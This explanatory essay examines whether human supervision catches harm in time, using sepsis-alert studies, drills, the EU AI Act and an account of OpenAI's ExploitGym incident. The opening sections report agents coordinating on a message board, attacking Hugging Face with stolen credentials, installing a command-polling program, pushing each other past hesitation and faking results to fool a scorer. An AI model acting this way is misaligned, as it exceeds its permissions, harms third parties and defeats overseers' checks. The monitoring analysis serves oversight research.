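Stopping the agents also takes time. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym tests by 20 July, but it was still finding and shutting down a related version of the main model on 29 July. It is developing tools to halt every test of a given kind at once. Pausing a single agent would achieve little, because the agents shared their discoveries. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that hundreds of agents were using the method behind the first leak within hours.

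Stopping the agents also doesn't undo what they have already done. They had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. A pause at OpenAI would have cut off new commands from the agents, but Hugging Face would still have had to remove the program and replace the stolen credentials.

Some harms would happen too fast for the rules to prevent, even if everything worked. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Preventing harm at that speed requires a check before each action. OpenAI has such a system for its coding agents but did not use it on the ExploitGym tests. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run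 it tested.

The pause rule will also interrupt some harmless tests. A hacking test is likely to trigger far more alerts than ordinary coding, because the agents' legitimate work resembles an attack. If most pauses are unnecessary, staff may become quicker to dismiss alerts as false. OpenAI will therefore need to record how often staff dismiss alerts and whether they are right.

### The claim about the new monitor

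OpenAI claims that its current monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If "breached" refers to the first leak, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before the agents shared the Hugging Face credentials. The monitor would therefore have had to react to something earlier, such as the message board or the agents' escape to the internet.

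This is plausible because those signs had appeared by 8 July. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised. Greenblatt found that agents often tried to fool the test's automatic scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked results from the agents' tools, but these were obvious trial runs. The investigators saw no successful tampering with the original transcripts for 7 to 13 July.

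Hindsight may make the monitor look better than it is. OpenAI used the findings of its investigation to improve the monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed version includes those improvements, OpenAI tested the monitor on the same incident it had used to improve it. The next group of agents may misbehave in a different way or write less openly.

OpenAI also gave no false alarm rate with the claim, which matters because a monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would have caught this one too. A page would have prevented the break-in only if someone had acted on it. The test continued after the alert on 27 June, which came much earlier than the one OpenAI describes.

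### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

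The investigation covered little of what happened before and after the attack. METR's full report of the same name (2026) gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt writes that virtually all of the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators therefore had little evidence about the first alert and none about OpenAI's response on 19 July.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims, so they can't confirm that the new monitor would have paged anyone in time.

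OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate its key findings. Hugging Face's records provide a separate account of the attack, but they can't show what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June or why they let the test continue. OpenAI's own account is the only published evidence on those two questions.

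## Testing whether supervision still prevents harm

An organisation can investigate an alert and still fail to prevent the harm, as OpenAI did on 27 June. To find out whether supervision works, an organisation has to compare the time of each intervention with the time of the harm.

### Four measurements

For each harmful case, the organisation should record when the anomaly began, when an alert reached a person, when the intervention took effect and when the point of no return came. It can then work out:

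- the lead time of each alert, which is the time from the alert reaching a person to the point of no return
- the share of harmful cases in which an intervention took effect before the point of no return
- the share of alerts that nobody answered
- the number of harms that produced no alert

In the first storage tank example, the lead time was 50 seconds if the operator noticed the first alarm and 40 seconds if the operator noticed only the repeat. The operator and the valve together needed 45 seconds, so only the first alarm came early enough.

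The second measurement has to include every harmful case, even those without an alert. Otherwise a monitor that misses most of the harm can score perfectly on the few cases it catches. The invented figures below show how a company's usual statistics can improve while it prevents less:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts handled | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Average response time, all alerts | 6.1 min | 2.4 min |
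| Average response time, true alerts | 20 min | 30 min |
| Harmful cases | 100 | 100 |
| – no alert | 20 | 40 |
| – alert, but nobody answered | 5 | 12 |
| – answered too late | 15 | 21 |
| – stopped in time | 60 | 27 |

True alerts waited longer because they were queued behind false ones. The first two rows don't show this delay, only that the team handled three times as many alerts in less than half the average time. Nearly all the extra alerts were false, and staff dismissed them in about two minutes each, which lowered the average.

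Harms that trigger no alert are the hardest to count. At its looser cut-off, the company with 48,000 daily agent sessions misses a little over two harmful sessions a day, or about 1 in 20,000 of the sessions that trigger no alert. Someone who checked 1,000 of those sessions at random would probably find no harmful ones. It is more efficient to check sessions that scored just below the cut-off, follow up customer complaints, and plant faults to see whether the monitor detects them.

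It is also hard to measure how early a successful intervention came, because the harm never happens. If the harmful action was scheduled, the company can use the scheduled time. An engineer who cancels a 14:30 deletion at 14:26 was four minutes early. If there was no schedule, the company has to estimate the point of no return, for instance by running the same actions in an isolated copy of the system.

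### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have tested these ideas on alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so an alert is useful if it prompts doctors to start treatment sooner. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk every few minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

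In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

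The study also measured the model's AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would get 0.5. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than its developer had reported.

### Alerts that follow the doctor

Even that score may have been too high. Studies like this one usually count an alert as early if it comes before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors often start treatment before then. Suppose a doctor orders a blood test at 10:00 and antibiotics at 10:30, the alert sounds at 11:00, and the patient meets the criteria at 11:30. Under the usual method, the alert counts as half an hour early, although the doctor had already suspected sepsis for an hour.

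Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They scored the Epic model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time excluding more of its later predictions. The strictest version kept only predictions made before the patient met the criteria and before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis.

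| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed the first order before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so the usual evaluation method credited the model with detecting sepsis in many patients whom doctors were already testing or treating. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score and trigger an alert for sepsis the doctor already suspected.

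Some of the drop occurs because hospitals know less about a patient early in the stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's. The strictest evaluation may also be slightly unfair, because a doctor can order a lactate test without seriously suspecting sepsis. But the Epic model would have flagged only one in five sepsis cases early enough to give anyone new information.

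Suppose a monitor for AI agents treats a revoked password as a sign of trouble. It will score highly on past incidents even if it can't give early warning, because engineers revoke passwords once they have found a problem. A fair test should exclude everything recorded after a person first stepped in.

### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before doctors had acted. The model's median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at one health system to 7.1 hours at another.

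These medians cover only the patients the model flagged, and the researchers set the threshold to flag 60% of sepsis cases. At Oregon Health & Science University, the median lead was 3.4 hours, but about a quarter of the flagged patients had almost no lead. If the model flagged 60% of sepsis patients there and a quarter of those alerts gave doctors no new information, at most about 45% of sepsis patients got a useful early warning.

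The study also left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each health system, because those patients became septic within an hour without a blood count, which the model needs for a reliable score. These are some of the fastest cases, so leaving them out probably makes the lead times look better. The alerts were live during the study, so tests that doctors ordered because of an alert could make a patient more likely to count as a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate.

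Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. They might not look at most of these alerts. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

An alert's lead time also depends on the chosen deadline. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. An alert three hours before that point would therefore have come, on average, four hours after these clinicians wanted to start. They were reading tidy summaries, which probably made sepsis easier to spot than on a busy ward.

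### Does a faster response save lives?

An early alert can fail to help if the response changes nothing. In 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues studied outcomes for TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, in 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

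This doesn't prove that answering quickly saved those patients, because nobody assigned the response times at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a late answer may be a sign of an overwhelmed team, whose patients may do worse with or without an alert. Patients with confusing symptoms may also get a later response and be harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for as many differences as they could, but were limited to what the hospitals had recorded. They also compared fast responses to an alert with slow ones, so the results can't show what would have happened without an alert.

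Randomised trials can show whether supervision still prevents harm, and two published in 2025 gave different results. In both, researchers switched on an alert at different sites in random order, so they could compare each site before and after the switch while allowing for changes over time.

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested an alert in four children's emergency departments. The alert was meant to get children treated before they went into septic shock, when blood pressure or circulation fails. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, about 39% of children got early treatment whether or not staff could see the alert, and the alert made no material difference to how often shock occurred or how soon children got antibiotics.

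The other trial, SCREEN, covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals and used a simple score instead of machine learning. The alert ran silently on each ward until researchers made it visible. Once staff could see it, they ordered more lactate tests and ordered fluids about twice as often. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by 15% in relative terms, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2025), but emergency calls for collapsed patients, new kidney dialysis and one type of gut infection increased.

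Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the trial's report for dwelling on the relative reduction and never discussing whether the absolute reduction is big enough to matter. If 4% of patients on a ward die, for example, a 15% reduction saves six lives per 1,000 patients. An inexpensive alert would still be worth having for that effect, but most readers would expect a much larger one from "15% fewer deaths."

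The results may have differed because emergency staff were already watching the children closely, while patients on an ordinary ward can go hours between checks, so alerts are more useful there. The trials also differed in their patients, alerts and treatments, so this is only a guess.

A company that supervises AI agents could test whether a new monitor's alerts prevent harm by running it on all its agents but showing supervisors the alerts for only half of them, chosen at random. It could then compare how much harm each half does. Hiding alerts about severe harms would be wrong, but the company could plant faults and check whether supervisors catch them, which would provide some of the same evidence.

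### Unannounced drills

Serious incidents are too rare to show how fast a team responds, so an organisation has to stage harmless ones. In a drill at the agent company, a test agent might use an unlisted password to log in to a decoy database and schedule the deletion of a fake customer table. The alert goes through the real monitor to the engineer on duty, who doesn't know it is a drill. The response time is measured from when the agent uses the password to when the deletion can no longer run.

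Some drills should run at three in the morning, and some while 20 other alerts are waiting. In others, the first person on the list could be deliberately unreachable, to test whether the alert moves on to the second. If nobody responds, the drill tests the fallback.

The fault used in a drill has to be harmless even if every safeguard fails. A few people need to know about the drill so they can call it off if a real incident begins. The engineer's response must not shut down anything that customers depend on. It is fairer to tell staff that drills happen, without telling them when, and to use the results to fix the system instead of punishing whoever was slow.

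### How many drills are enough

As with the response tests described earlier, about 60 drills without a late response are enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. If the true share of late responses is p, the chance that n drills in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for 60 drills and a 5% failure rate is only 4.6%. A quick approximation for any clean record, at the same confidence, is:

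- highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of drills

| Drills, none late | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

(The approximation is slightly too high for small numbers, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

Ten successful drills are weak evidence that supervisors will act in time. The supervisors of the runaway machine, who were late in 14% of cases, would pass ten drills in a row about 22% of the time. If supervisors are late in one of 60 drills, their true rate of late responses could be as high as 7.7%. To bring that upper limit back down to 5%, the company would need 93 drills in total with no more than one late response.

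At one drill a week, 60 drills take more than a year and 300 take almost six years. By then the agents, the monitor and half the staff may have changed, so the early results may no longer apply. A company that needs to show a 1% failure rate will usually do better to add an automatic stop, which it can test hundreds of times in an afternoon.

The totals can also hide how few drills covered the conditions that matter most. If 50 of the 60 drills take place by day and ten at night, the night shift has passed only ten, and its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The company needs 60 night drills to make the 5% claim about that shift.

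### When drills mislead

Drills often differ from real incidents in ways that staff notice. If every drill involves the same decoy database, engineers will soon recognise it. They may then respond quickly because they know someone is timing them, or mistake a real attack for another drill and ignore it.

Frequent drills also change what supervisors expect. If a team normally gets one true alert in 25, and drills raise that to one in five, staff have more reason to take each alert seriously. That may justify running drills, but the results then apply to a team that gets them regularly, and the improvement may fade if the drills stop.

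Engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and they probably built the monitor to catch the same ones. OpenAI may have had this problem when it tested its new monitor on an incident that had helped shape the monitor's design. It helps to have someone outside the team design the faults and to base some of them on accidents at other companies.

A drill usually involves a single fault. Waymo's remote staff could have passed many drills with one confused car and still fallen behind during the San Francisco power cut. Drills also can't reproduce the stress of a real emergency, and neither can the fire demonstrations at nuclear plants. A failed drill is therefore more informative than a successful one, because a team that responds late to a simple fault on a quiet night will probably be late for a worse one.

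### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Gaube and colleagues say this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove.

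The article doesn't set a time limit or require proof that an intervention would take effect before the harm. The EU's trading rules, by contrast, require alerts within five seconds. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if the stop always comes too late. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures defined in advance. A provider could include the time margin among those measures, but the Act doesn't require this. A system with a working stop button and a trained supervisor might therefore seem to comply even if nobody had checked that the supervisor could press the button in time.

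These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Kind of system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery will follow its own rules, to which the European Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

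Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Many AI agents may never be covered, since an agent that writes ordinary software probably doesn't fall under a listed use or form part of a regulated product.

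### Signs that supervision has become retrospective

| Sign | Repair |
|---|---|
| Alerts usually arrive after someone has started to deal with the problem | Retest the monitor using only data from before anyone acted, and look for earlier signs to trigger it |
| Supervisors make the right decision, but the stop takes effect too late | Delay the risky action, make the stop faster or stop the system automatically |
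| The average response gets faster while true alerts wait longer | Report true alerts separately and reduce the false ones |
| Alerts go unanswered at night or at weekends | Name one person on duty and a second in reserve, and run fewer systems when the desk is short-staffed |
| Customers or other companies report harm before the monitor does | Add a detector for that kind of harm and search past records for other cases |
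| Supervisors approve or dismiss almost everything | Ask them less often, show them the consequences and plant faults to see what they catch |
| Incident reports give the time of the response but not of the harm | Record the point of no return for every case, including those stopped in time |
| The system has changed since the last drills | Measure the available time again, reset the thresholds and repeat the drills |
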